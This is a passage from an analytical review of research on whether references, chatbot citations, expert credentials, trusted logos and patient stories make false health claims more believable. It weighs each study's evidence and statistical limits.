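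A smaller experiment, with 85 undergraduates, came closer to testing references alone. Participants read pseudoscientific texts that had academic-style references, names with credentials, one of two other styles, or none of these. References increased perceived credibility by 0.83, about twice the effect of credentialed names (0.42), and made the texts seem more scientific. But belief in the pseudoscience did not change in any condition. Similarly, in experiments on paranormal claims, a scientific-sounding rationale made parapsychologists seem more credible but did not make readers more inclined to believe in the paranormal.

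This appears to contradict *Misplaced trust*, which reports effects on belief. Much of the conflict comes from how that paper measured belief. Only one of the six items in its "belief" score asked whether the article was probably true, and another asked whether it was plausible. The other four asked whether it was strong, credible, convincing or informative. By this report's definitions, the score measures perceived credibility at least as much as belief.

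Putnam and Phelps (2017), in *The Citation Effect*, asked people to judge whether trivia statements were true, with and without an in-text citation (author and year in brackets). The citation made statements seem slightly more likely to be true. This is the cleanest comparison, since only the citation changes. Trivia is also a favourable case for finding an effect, because few people have any reason to resist a fact about geography or animals.

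The evidence suggests that a reference clearly makes a false claim look more credible but has a smaller effect on whether people believe it. The effect on belief is probably largest for unfamiliar claims, such as one about a new supplement, and smallest for claims people made up their minds about long ago. An estimate of 0.1 or 0.2 for the effect on belief would fit these results better than 0.43, though no experiment has directly measured this effect for a false health article.

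The effect doesn't seem limited to pseudoscience. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment Using Textual Credibility Signals* (2024) describes an experiment in which explicit citations made news articles more credible to readers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), a single citation also raised trust in chatbot answers, and five citations raised it no more than one did. Kuru and Zhang cite research showing that misinformation on the social network X gets more reposts when it invokes a scientific authority.

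Readers may also respond to details within the reference. In *Starstruck by journal prestige and citation counts*, Eika and Sandnes (2022) asked 148 students, most of them undergraduates with little research experience, which publications they would trust. Citation counts and recency influenced them most, while authors' names, publication type and country of origin had less influence. This suggests that untrained readers judge a reference by features that are poor evidence of whether the study is sound or even exists. But the questionnaire asked about references on their own, so it doesn't show that a recent date makes the accompanying claim more believable.

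### References in corrections

Lande-Brenner, Ecker and Mayo (2026), in *When scientific sources fail to convince*, found that citing science often doesn't help people who are correcting falsehoods. It should help them if scientific sources make falsehoods more convincing. In three experiments, participants read a simulated WhatsApp conversation containing disinformation about COVID-19 vaccines. The conversation included either no correction, a correction without a source, or a correction that cited science. In the first two experiments, from early 2021, the correction citing science backfired. In the third, from 2024, it had no effect on people who were sceptical of the vaccines.

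The third experiment, which tested corrections of the false claim that the vaccine causes heart disease, has the clearest numbers, in the supplement to the preprint *When Science Alone Fails to Convince*. Among sceptics, average belief was 6.87 with no correction, 6.97 after a correction without a source and 6.90 after one citing science. These averages are practically identical, given standard deviations of about 1.6 to 1.9. Vaccine supporters barely believed the claim to begin with. On a separate question about heart attacks, both kinds of correction lowered their belief a little further.

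The sceptics' reaction fits the trust results in *Misplaced trust*, where scientific content had no effect on readers who distrusted science. The backfire in 2021 fits less well, because most of those participants supported the vaccine (225 of 287 in the first experiment and 232 of 287 in the second). Lande-Brenner and colleagues point to how uncertain everyone was at that stage of the pandemic. The backfire may also be statistical noise. With 287 people divided among six groups, each group had about 48, enough to reliably detect only differences of nearly 0.6 or more.

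Evidence for backfire effects is also weak. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports failing to replicate an earlier experiment in which repeating vaccine myths to debunk them increased belief in them. A prominent meta-analysis had concluded that corrections of science misinformation do not work on average (d = 0.11, with an interval that included zero), but Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this null result came from wrongly combining two types of effect. It is therefore safer to conclude that a scientific source sometimes adds nothing to a correction than that it makes matters worse.

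Lande-Brenner and colleagues also tested whether three short prompts telling people to pay attention to facts and experts would help. Among sceptics in 2024 who saw the correction citing science, belief was 6.01 with the prompts and 6.90 without them. Most of that improvement did not depend on the correction, because the prompts also lowered belief from 6.87 to 6.30 among sceptics who saw no correction. Among sceptics given the prompts, the difference between no correction (6.30) and a correction citing science (6.01) was small enough to be chance. The 2021 results are more favourable, since the prompts made a large difference only when the correction cited science. The preprint's abstract says that the prompts "reversed" the negative outcomes, but the published version says only that they "attenuated" them, which is closer to the numbers for sceptics.

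Citing scientific sources has made corrections more effective in other settings. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* describes an experiment in which trainee teachers read texts refuting popular myths about the brain. The texts were identical except that some credited the refutation to research in educational psychology and others to the experience of fellow teachers. The versions citing research reduced belief in the myths more.

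That experiment and *Misplaced trust* both compared science with another source, and both found science more persuasive. Lande-Brenner and colleagues compared science with no source and found no advantage unless people had first seen the prompts. The studies' topics and readers differ too much to be sure, but this is another reason to suspect that some of the 0.43 reflects readers' low opinion of the activists.

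## Do links and references under a chatbot's answer raise trust even when they are wrong?

References make people trust a chatbot's answer slightly more, and replacing a good reference with a bad one makes little difference, probably because few people open them. The evidence is weaker for health than for other topics. Most of the answers in these studies were accurate, unlike the articles in the experiments on scientific references, which were false. The studies also measured trust in an answer, so they can't show whether a reference helps a planted falsehood change what people believe.

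### References under Google's AI answers

The largest study, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), is a preregistered experiment with 4,927 American adults, run in March and April 2024. Li and Aral collected answers to nine queries from Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above search results. One group of 814 people saw only the text, and another of 785 saw the same text with clickable references. The remaining groups saw other designs, such as coloured highlighting on uncertain statements.

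Participants rated all nine answers from 1 to 7 for how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy they were. The trust score was the average of these five ratings, with the bias rating reversed. Participants also rated how willing they were to share each answer with an interested friend. The table gives the effects in points on the 1 to 7 scale, with standard errors in brackets.

| Change to the answer | Trust | Willingness to share |
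| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding references | +0.091 (0.020) | +0.121 (0.029) |
| Making one of the references invalid | −0.021 (0.014) | −0.008 (0.026) |
| Highlighting uncertain statements | −0.157 (0.020) | −0.179 (0.029) |

The gain from references is very small. Regression statistics in the supplement imply a standard deviation of about 1.25 for trust, so d is roughly 0.07, about a third of the conventional "small" effect. The gain is also less certain than the standard errors in the table imply, because they treat nine ratings from the same person as independent. Li and Aral ran a better check by repeatedly reshuffling people among the groups to see how often chance alone would produce such a gain. This gave p-values of 0.030 for trust and 0.044 for sharing, both below the usual 0.05 threshold but not by much.

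To test whether invalid references affect trust, Li and Aral altered one reference in seven of the nine answers. They used a dead link in five and a working link to an irrelevant page in two. Each person in the reference group saw three altered answers and four with only valid references. Neither kind of bad link detectably reduced trust, though the estimate for irrelevant links is imprecise. This was a mild test, since every altered answer still had at least one valid reference.

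Google's answer about government policy to fight inflation was an accidental, harsher test because it included policies for fighting *deflation* and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References still significantly raised trust in that answer.

### The result for vaccines and healthcare

References significantly raised trust for only three of the nine queries: inflation, jobs replaced by AI, and civilian oversight of the police. They did not significantly raise trust for the queries about how often adults need vaccines and whether universal healthcare would be good for Americans' health. The healthcare query is about policy, so the vaccine query was the only medical one in the experiment.

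With about 800 people in each group, however, a test on a single query had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a gain of 0.09. If references had the same small effect on every query, about three of the nine tests would come out significant, and three did. But in a separate test, the gain varied between queries by more than chance would predict (p = 0.01, or 0.03 after correction for multiple tests). Vaccines may be a real exception, or the test may have missed an effect there, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

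Li and Aral also had to exclude the vaccine query from the comparison between valid and invalid references, because Google's original answer already misreported its source. The answer limited a booster recommended every ten years to people aged 19 to 26, while the cited article gave a much wider age range. Their finding that validity makes no difference therefore comes from six policy and economic questions and one about climate change.

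A more recent experiment suggests that medicine may be different. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a correct or incorrect chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with a confidence rating, sources or no indicator. The indicators had small effects on how people saw the answer, and these disappeared once people learned whether it was right. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. People may demand more of a medical answer because a mistake could do more harm, as the heuristic-systematic model would predict.

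### Citations chosen at random

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, which found that one citation raised trust as much as five, also tested irrelevant citations. In March 2024, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The citations were bracketed numbers that showed a web address when hovered over. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 110 got addresses of pages that a search engine had found for that answer. The other 87 got random addresses from other participants' questions, so an answer about the distance to the Moon might cite a page about sales software.

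Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, an effect size (d) of 0.16 to 0.19. After adjustment for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39. Trust was 0.27 lower with random citations than with relevant ones, which leaves a gain of about 0.13 over no citations. The researchers conclude that even random citations raise trust, but they did not test that 0.13 gain directly. Its standard error must be around 0.1, and larger after accounting for each person's ten ratings, so the true gain could be zero.

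Most of the 0.27 drop is probably a chance difference between the 87 people and the 110. Readers could not tell a random citation from a relevant one without moving the mouse over it, and they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). For a tenth of the answers to lower the average by 0.27, trust in those answers would have to fall by nearly three points, but answers whose random citations people had checked still averaged 7.55. The researchers also found no fall in trust on later questions after someone checked a random citation. If the drop is mostly chance, random citations work about as well as relevant ones on readers who never check them, which would agree with Li and Aral.

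Trust was lower when people checked the citations, but participants chose which ones to check, and someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to look. Low trust may therefore cause checking, which is how the researchers interpret the result. The result does not show that persuading people to check would make them more sceptical of bad answers. Testing that would require assigning checking at random, for instance by opening the cited page automatically for half of the readers.

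### How often people open the sources

Outside experiments, people rarely open the sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) uses a month of web browsing that the Pew Research Center recorded from 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

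The 1% figure is somewhat too low, because Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three sources, and phones may show no sources until the user taps a button. The recordings also cover searches of every kind, and people may be more careful about a drug than about a film. But the true figure would have to be many times higher for checking to be common.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) watched 12 students use nine chatbots. The students were told to evaluate the accuracy of each answer, so the conditions favoured checking.

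| Study | Setting | Form of checking | How often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Everyday Google searches | Clicking on a source | About 1% of visits |
| *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* | Rating answers to one's own questions | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Judging the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers | Moving the mouse over a reference | About 22% |
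| Ouyang and Narechania | Judging the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers | Clicking on a reference | About 12% |

ChatGPT had the highest rates of the nine chatbots. Satisfaction with most of the chatbots was still above 4 out of 5, and students often agreed with an answer without looking at its references.

There is less evidence about medical questions, but the findings are similar. *Will Gen Z users look for evidence to verify QA System-generated answers?* (Gayen, Demner-Fushman and Gupta, 2025) found that only a few users of a medical question-answering system followed its links, whatever the page layout. Those who did made better health decisions, but again, they had chosen to check, and people who follow links may make better decisions anyway.

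In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, most said they verify answers at least some of the time. This is compatible with the 1%, because someone who checks one answer in fifty does verify sometimes. Many respondents also said they look for information elsewhere, which a count of clicks on the cited sources would miss.

The answers that most need checking may be more likely to lack sources. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) collected Google's AI Overviews for 3,481 medical questions. Overviews with citations had 8.5 sources on average, but 327 overviews (9%) cited none. Longer, more complex and riskier questions were more likely to get an overview without citations.

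### When a medical citation seems to support a wrong answer

Opening the source does not always help, even for experts. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, and then saw an AI system's answer with the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported that answer and decided whether to change their own. The system helped overall, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

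The most informative cases are those in which the physician and the system disagreed and one of them was right.

| Case | A citation seemed to support the AI's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI was right, and the physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| The AI was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

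Physicians almost always kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong and its citations looked irrelevant, but they abandoned it in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support the wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that these seemingly supportive passages were about the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence to settle the question. This somewhat supports Jeong's hypothesis that a real but unsuitable paper is more dangerous than an obvious fake.

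However, the bottom row contains only 48 decisions, and nobody assigned citation quality at random. The physicians judged the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so being convinced by the answer may have led some of them to rate the passage beneath it more generously. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are imprecise and observational. They call for an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with evidence that supports them, evidence that merely shares their topic, evidence that contradicts them, or no citations.

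Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, deliberately varied the citations, but used general trivia and only six participants. The chatbot gave right and wrong answers equally often, with a link that either supported the answer or had nothing to do with it. Overall, participants accepted 60% of answers with matching links and 55% of those with mismatched links. They checked the link 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it didn't. When they checked the link, they accepted 58% of answers with matching links and 16% of those with mismatched links.

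The numbers behind this contrast are hard to reconcile. They imply that people accepted about 99% of the unchecked answers with mismatched links but only 62% of the unchecked answers with matching ones, although nobody could tell these apart without checking. With six people, this may be an accident of who checked what, but it is a reason not to rely on the study. The increase in checking is the more useful result, and it needs a larger test on health questions.

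### Why an unopened link can reassure

References most likely raise trust because readers take them as a sign that they could check the answer. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* draws on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means being willing to stop monitoring them, as when a customer leaves a mechanic to repair a car unwatched. Citations give readers a way to monitor a chatbot, and the researchers argue that having this option raises trust whether or not readers use it.

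It is sensible to take references as a sign of reliability when the author is human. A doctor who cites a trial in an article knows that any colleague could look it up and expose a false claim, so the reference is some evidence that the doctor has done the work. A language model has no reputation to lose when it invents a trial. And if people click on a source in only one visit out of a hundred, an invented reference can reassure many readers before anyone discovers it.

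Readers may also assume that the chatbot has already checked its answer. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed took a high confidence rating to mean that the chatbot had verified its answer, and concluded, "So I wouldn't need to do that". A row of links could easily give the same impression.

This explanation fits the finding that five citations raise trust no more than one, because a single link is enough to show that checking is possible. It also fits the weak effect of dead and irrelevant links, which look the same as good ones until someone clicks. It fits the dermatology study less well, because those physicians read the passages but misjudged them.

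References may also raise trust by making an answer look thorough, or because readers treat each one as an endorsement by whoever runs the cited website. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving all readers the same list of sources, as working links for half of them and as plain text naming no findable page for the rest. If people are reassured because they could check the sources, the links should raise trust more, even among readers who never click.

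## Do expert names and trusted institutions add credibility to false claims?

A trusted institution's name makes a false message somewhat more believable. In the best experiment, adding the BBC's logo to a falsehood raised belief by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The evidence on individual doctors comes mostly from social media, where antivaccine accounts with medical credentials get more retweets than similar accounts without them. Vague attributions such as "doctors say" seem to help much less, and in one small study tweets that used them got fewer retweets and likes.

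These kinds of attribution give readers different information for judging a claim. "Dr Orla Finch, a cardiologist, recommends vitamin Q" names a person whose qualifications a reader could look up. "The World Health Organization recommends vitamin Q" relies on a reputation the reader already knows. "Doctors recommend vitamin Q" doesn't name anyone. The articles that O'Brien and colleagues tested cited scientists at prominent universities, so they combined personal expertise with institutional reputation.

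### False news with the BBC's logo

In *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users a mock-up of a message about climate change or voter identification and asked them to imagine that someone they knew had posted it. The experiment did not test health claims. The researchers randomly assigned each person a true or false message, either with no source or with the BBC News logo, web address and a link. Participants rated the message from 0 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true), with 2 meaning "not sure".

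| Message | No source | BBC News |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False | 1.65 | 1.89 |
| True | 1.84 | 2.01 |

The logo raised the rating of false messages by 0.24 points. With a standard deviation of 1.15, d is about 0.2, half the effect O'Brien and colleagues found when they compared scientists with activists. This is a fairer estimate of what a trusted name adds, because the comparison message cited nobody. Readers also rated directly whether the message was true, which comes closer to measuring belief. Even with the logo, the average reader was unsure whether the false message was true.

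Vaccari and colleagues emphasise that people responded to false messages from "the BBC" no differently from true ones. This clearly holds when the true messages had no source. When both messages had the logo, the true one scored about 0.12 higher, and the published confidence intervals imply a p-value of about 0.05, so a small difference may well exist.

The true and false messages were also very similar. The false climate message said the Sun's natural cycle would cool the Earth by 2°C this century, while the true one said 0.1 to 0.2°C. Few readers could tell which figure was right, with or without a logo. A false health claim that contradicts common knowledge might gain less from a forged source.

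Across true and false messages, the logo also made people less likely to say they would ask the sender for more information (1.55 against 1.78 on a 0 to 4 scale) and more likely to say they would stay silent. They were slightly more willing to forward the message, but this result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running 18 tests. The reluctance to ask questions may matter more, because WhatsApp encrypts its messages and so cannot moderate them as a public social network can. A friend's sceptical reply may be the only challenge a falsehood gets.

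An effect should be easier to find with the BBC than with other news organisations, because 61% of the British public trusted it in 2023, more than any other. Participants also had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds, which gave them time to notice the logo. Vaccari and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with weaker results. In Hong Kong, crediting a protest story to a pro-opposition news outlet made no difference overall, and changed perceptions only among people on the other side of the dispute. In the second experiment, making publishers more or less visible on real headlines mattered only when the publisher's reputation clashed with the headline's plausibility, such as when a reputable outlet had published something misleading. A forged attribution creates that kind of clash, so it could have more influence than a publisher's name usually does.

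The evidence about health claims is thinner but supports the same conclusion. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Xie and Li in which 120 people found AI-generated health news harder to detect when it came from an authoritative source. It also describes an experiment with 543 people in which corrections of misinformation worked better when they came from a government health authority than from a chatbot or an unspecified source. The first sample is small and the second experiment tested true statements, so neither gives a good estimate of how much credibility a health agency's name adds to a false claim.

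### Antivaccine doctors on Twitter

Some real experts make false health claims. Andrew Wakefield, a former physician, promoted the myth that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. In *Perceived experts are prevalent and influential within an antivaccine community on Twitter*, Harris, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2024) looked beyond such famous cases by studying Twitter accounts that posted about COVID-19 vaccines in April 2021.

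They counted someone as a "perceived expert" if their profile contained a signal such as "Dr", "MD" or "retired nurse". They did not verify these credentials, and even included possible parodies such as "Dr Evil", because they expected readers not to verify them either. Because false credentials counted the same as real ones, the study is more relevant to fabricated experts. The antivaccine community had 185 perceived experts, just under 10% of its individual English-language users.

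Accounts with credentials may differ from other accounts in many ways, so simply comparing their retweets would be misleading. Harris and colleagues therefore used propensity score matching. They estimated how likely each account was to belong to a perceived expert, given its follower count, age, verification status, posting habits and position in the network. They then compared each expert with the three non-experts whose estimated probabilities were closest.

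The antivaccine experts' median post got 1.43 times as many retweets as expected from the matched accounts (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.99). Their median post had no detectable advantage in likes, but they had more posts with many likes or retweets. The retweet interval barely excludes no effect, so the advantage could be anything from trivial to a doubling.

Matching makes it unlikely that the experts did better simply because they had more followers or posted more often, but it cannot rule out differences the researchers did not measure. Doctors may write more convincingly about vaccines, or already be known from television. They also linked to academic research more often than other users. Harris and colleagues matched accounts on how often they posted links, but not on what they linked to, so the papers could explain some of the extra retweets, rather than the "MD".

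Matching can also leave out part of a credential's effect. If a medical title attracts followers, comparing accounts with equal followings excludes that benefit. The true advantage could therefore be larger or smaller than 1.43.

The retweet comparison covered all of an account's vaccine posts without separating false claims from true ones. Perceived experts in the antivaccine community were about as likely as other members to have shared a link from an unreliable source (30% versus 31%), so they did spread some misinformation. But retweets don't measure persuasion, because people who already oppose vaccines can retweet a doctor without changing their minds.

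Harris and colleagues had expected credentials to help antivaccine accounts more than provaccine ones, because people may find a surprising source, such as a doctor who opposes vaccines, more persuasive. Their main analysis found no significant difference. However, they cite an experiment with a fictional vaccine in which doctors' messages against it were especially influential. Participants also passed these messages on more effectively than doctors' messages in favour. *Misrepresenting Scientific Consensus on COVID-19* (2021) also found that Twitter users amplified dissenting scientists much more than scientists who agreed with the consensus.

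Experts also have an advantage outside misinformation. In *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science*, scientists' tweets about COVID-19 papers got roughly 40% to 60% more retweets than other people's tweets about them. This is close to the 43% in the antivaccine community, and both results are observational.

Anyone can type "MD" into a profile, but a newly invented doctor may not get the same benefit, because the account would start without followers. Every account in the study by Harris and colleagues already had an audience. To be included, an account needed at least two users who had each retweeted it ten times or more.

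### "Taiwanese experts" and the CDC

In March 2020, some Twitter users claimed that gargling would kill the coronavirus, or that people could test themselves for it by holding their breath. *Misinformation more likely to use non-specific authority references* (McGlynn, Baryshevtsev and Dayton, 2020) examined 577 tweets that spread these myths and 645 that debunked them. Of the tweets spreading the myths, 71 (12%) credited a vague authority, such as "Taiwanese experts" or "a doctor friend". Another 55 (10%) credited a specific one, such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

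False tweets that cited a vague authority got fewer retweets (odds ratio 0.10, interval 0.02 to 0.51) and fewer likes (odds ratio 0.07, interval 0.02 to 0.37). An odds ratio of 0.10 would turn a 50% chance of a retweet into a 9% chance. Citing a specific authority made no detectable difference.

The size of this effect is hard to believe. The false tweets averaged 11 retweets each, but one had 2,836, so the results could depend on whether a few viral tweets happened to mention a vague authority. The statistical model also fits large accounts badly. It implies that every extra 1,000 followers multiplies the odds of a retweet by 1.10, so 100,000 extra followers would multiply them by nearly 14,000. An error that large could distort the model's other estimates.

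Something else about the tweets may also have put people off. A story credited to "Taiwanese experts" may be a copied chain message that many users have already seen and would ignore whoever it cited. The study is reasonable evidence that citing a vague authority does not help much, but weak evidence that it hurts.

The research on X (formerly Twitter) that Kuru and Zhang cite in *Alternative science against the corrupt elites* seems to contradict this finding. In *Scientific authority cues increase the spread of misinformation* (2026), Harrando, Cordova and Edelmann found that misinformation got more reposts when it included cues such as "according to the CDC".

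The two results are compatible if the kind of authority matters. Readers know the CDC and have an opinion of it, while "a doctor friend" has no reputation that would make a claim more credible and may even make it sound like a rumour. The BBC experiment, which also used a famous name, supports this explanation.

The remaining conflict is over specific authorities, for which McGlynn and colleagues found no effect. They had only 55 such tweets, so they could easily have missed the sort of increase that Harrando and colleagues report. Even with 71 tweets for vague authority, the upper end of their confidence interval was about 25 times the lower end. An equally wide interval centred on no effect would include odds ratios from 0.2 to 5.

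McGlynn and colleagues recommend treating a vague authority, such as "doctors say", as a warning sign. In their sample, 71 of the 82 tweets that cited one were spreading a myth. But 88% of the tweets that spread a myth did not cite one, so a reader who relied on this sign would miss most of the falsehoods. The sign will probably be even less useful against machine-written articles, because a language model can produce a full name, a speciality and a hospital just as easily as a vague authority.

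### When credentials count for less

People who already have a view on a topic may judge an expert by whether the expert agrees with them. In *Should We Retire the Concept of Source Credibility?*, Andrews, Walter and Atad (2026) examined this in two experiments, one with expert sources (474 participants) and one with nonexpert sources (411). They varied whether people learned a source's position on a scientific topic before or after the source's qualifications. Someone who hears the position first can use it to decide how much respect the qualifications deserve. They conclude that credibility is useful in some conditions and not in others, and they question the assumption that credible sources can communicate effectively about value-laden topics.

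The BBC result may not apply to every health claim. A cardiologist's name might help sell an unfamiliar supplement but do little to make a claim about vaccines more convincing to people who have already decided which doctors to believe.

The content of the advice matters too. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment conducted with 1,502 American adults in July 2025. Participants read conversations in which a patient got advice about diet and cholesterol, chest discomfort, and egg freezing. The researchers randomly attributed the advice to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. They separately varied how intuitive the advice was in the first two conversations and its political slant in the third.

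| Rating | Human nurse | "AI nurse" | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Whether the patient should follow the advice (1 to 4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |

The last two rows cover the cholesterol and chest-discomfort conversations. People rated the human nurse highest on every measure, but the advantage over the "AI nurse" shrank from 0.58 standard deviations for competence to about 0.37 for the credibility of the advice and about 0.24 for whether the patient should follow it. The last two figures are inferred from the standard errors. An impressive title can therefore improve people's view of the speaker much more than their view of the advice.

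Some of the advice was what most people would expect, and some was accurate but counterintuitive, such as recommending full-fat dairy products to someone with high cholesterol. Intuitive advice scored 0.34 points higher for credibility, about the same as the human nurse's advantage. Landrum and colleagues conclude that the message matters more than the source, which fits their results on whether the patient should follow the advice but not their results on credibility. If false advice works the same way, people may believe a falsehood that matches common sense even without an expert behind it.

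Calling the chatbot a specialised "AI nurse" gave it no overall advantage over ChatGPT. The "AI nurse" did seem more competent to people sceptical of medicine, such as those who said they understood their health better than most doctors. But the correlation was only 0.18 and the analysis was exploratory, so the result needs another test.

None of the advice in the experiment was false. Every version also named a source, so the experiment cannot show how much attributing a claim to a nurse adds compared with giving no source. The researchers removed anyone who failed to identify the source correctly, so the effects are probably smaller among people who barely notice who is speaking.

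### AI-generated doctors

The Conversation's *Why bad health information can seem so convincing* (2026) refers to recent reports of AI-generated "doctors" giving dubious health advice to millions of social media users. Some accounts copy the appearance and language of real clinicians, and viewers have no reliable way to check who made the videos or whether anyone qualified was involved.

These reports are evidence that people use synthetic doctors, but they don't show that the doctors persuade anyone. Many of the millions of views could have come from people who scrolled past or laughed, and the reports don't include a comparison group that received the same advice from an ordinary-looking person. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* argues that such videos may exploit viewers' reliance on a source's identity, which is plausible given the BBC experiment. Landrum and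 colleagues' results suggest that a synthetic doctor would be more convincing if viewers took it for a human, but their participants read text and always knew when the adviser was a machine.

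## Do patient stories persuade more than statistics?

On average, patient stories and statistics persuade about equally well. Stories do more to make a risk feel serious and to change what people intend to do, while statistics do more to change people's estimates of how common something is. Most of this research used stories written by people, and the few experiments with machine-written stories were not about false health claims.

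### Two experiments on vaccine falsehoods

Two experiments with false messages about COVID-19 vaccines seem to conflict. In one, adults recruited through the survey site Prolific read a falsehood supported by statistics, a personal story or both, while a control group read about drinking water. Readers rated the statistical version as more effective than either the story or the version with both.

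The other experiment compared stories with statistics, and misused real information with fabricated information. Readers judged the stories less false than the statistics and were less inclined to verify them. They also judged the misused information less false than the fabricated information. When the message was about how well the vaccines work, they were more willing to share the misused information too. This fits Jeong's hypothesis about real but unsuitable papers, although these readers were not judging citations.

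The two results are compatible, because a message can be a weak argument and still be hard to call false. Most people know that a figure based on thousands of patients is better evidence than one person's experience, so they may rate the figure as more effective. But "I had a fever for a week afterwards" gives a reader nothing to look up and little to dispute. *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence* (Clark, Green and Simons, 2019) found that speakers seem warmer when they tell stories and more competent when they use statistics. Readers may think about competence when they rate an argument and about sincerity when they decide whether to doubt it, but neither vaccine experiment tested this.

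The materials could also explain some of the disagreement. In a pilot for the experiment on verification, people found the stories far more personal than the statistical messages (d ≈ 1.7, calculated from the test statistic and assuming equal group sizes). They found the statistical messages only somewhat more statistical than the stories (d ≈ 0.4), and that difference was significant only in a one-tailed test. The experiment was therefore a better test of adding a story than of adding numbers.

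### The same stories with different questions

Betsch, Haase and colleagues (2015), in *The narrative bias revisited*, showed that whether stories or numbers seem more influential can depend on the question asked. They told 277 German students about a vaccine for an invented disease, dysomeria. Each student saw a statistic that put the chance of side effects at either 5% or 40%, then read 20 posts of about 55 words each from a simulated online forum. Either one or eight of the posts described side effects, and the rest described trouble-free vaccinations.

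The students answered three questions in varying order, and the main analysis used only each student's first answer. The table shows the differences between the high and low conditions in standard deviations. These differences are double the paper's regression coefficients.

| Question | Statistic of 40% instead of 5% | Eight bad stories instead of one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of side effects, as a percentage | 1.62 | 0.30 |
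| Chance of side effects, on a seven-point scale | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| How risky the vaccination is | 0.58 | 0.86 |

About 96% of the students could recall the statistic, and they relied on it heavily when asked for a percentage. When they were asked about risk, the stories influenced their answers at least as much as the statistic did. Only 94 students answered the risk question first, so the stories' larger effect on that question could be due to chance, but the difference between the results for risk and percentages is too large to be explained that way.

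Perceived risk, the judgement the stories affected most, was also the best predictor of whether students intended to get the vaccine. Its correlation with intention was −0.43, compared with −0.22 for the percentage estimate, although a correlation can't show that perceived risk caused the intention.

The stories had less influence on the risk ratings of students who had already estimated the probability. In this group, the gap due to stories was 0.32, compared with 1.02 for the statistic. It might therefore help to ask people how likely a side effect is before asking how worried they are. But Betsch and colleagues varied the order to check their measurements, and did not test it as a defence against falsehoods.

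Alarming stories also raised perceived risk more than reassuring stories lowered it. A reassuring story may therefore not cancel out an alarming one, even when both are true.

A second experiment, with 464 people recruited online, fixed the statistic at 20% and varied both the number of posts and the share that described side effects. Perceived risk rose with the share, but the number of posts had no detectable effect, so four posts about side effects out of ten led to about the same perceived risk as eight out of twenty. All the side effects were mild, such as fever, a rash or insomnia.

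### The same cases as stories or as a summary

A fairer comparison of the two formats presents the same cases in both. Betsch, Renkewitz and Haase did this in *Effect of narrative reports about vaccine adverse events and bias-awareness disclaimers* (2013). Their 458 participants saw stories, summary statistics or both from a simulated network of 20 patients, of whom 1, 7 or 17 had side effects. The summary influenced perceived risk the least, the stories influenced it more, and the combination influenced it the most.

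In the Prolific experiment, by contrast, readers rated the combination as less effective than statistics alone. The two experiments again measured different outcomes, since one asked about the message and the other about the vaccine. A story could make a message seem less rigorous while making the danger feel more real.

Some participants in the patient-network experiment also saw a disclaimer about the bias that stories can cause, and the network influenced them less. But such a disclaimer could also make people discount genuine reports of side effects.

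The feelings in a story may matter more than its details. In *The Influence of Narrative v. Statistical Information on Perceiving Vaccination Risks* (Betsch, Ulshöfer and colleagues, 2011), people saw a statistic and then read ten forum stories. The review *Risks and Benefits of Web-Based Patient Narratives* reports that perceived risk rose with the number of stories describing side effects, which explained about 12% of the variation. That test involved only about 60 people. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* reports that highly emotional stories had a greater effect on perceived risk, while richly detailed ones did not.

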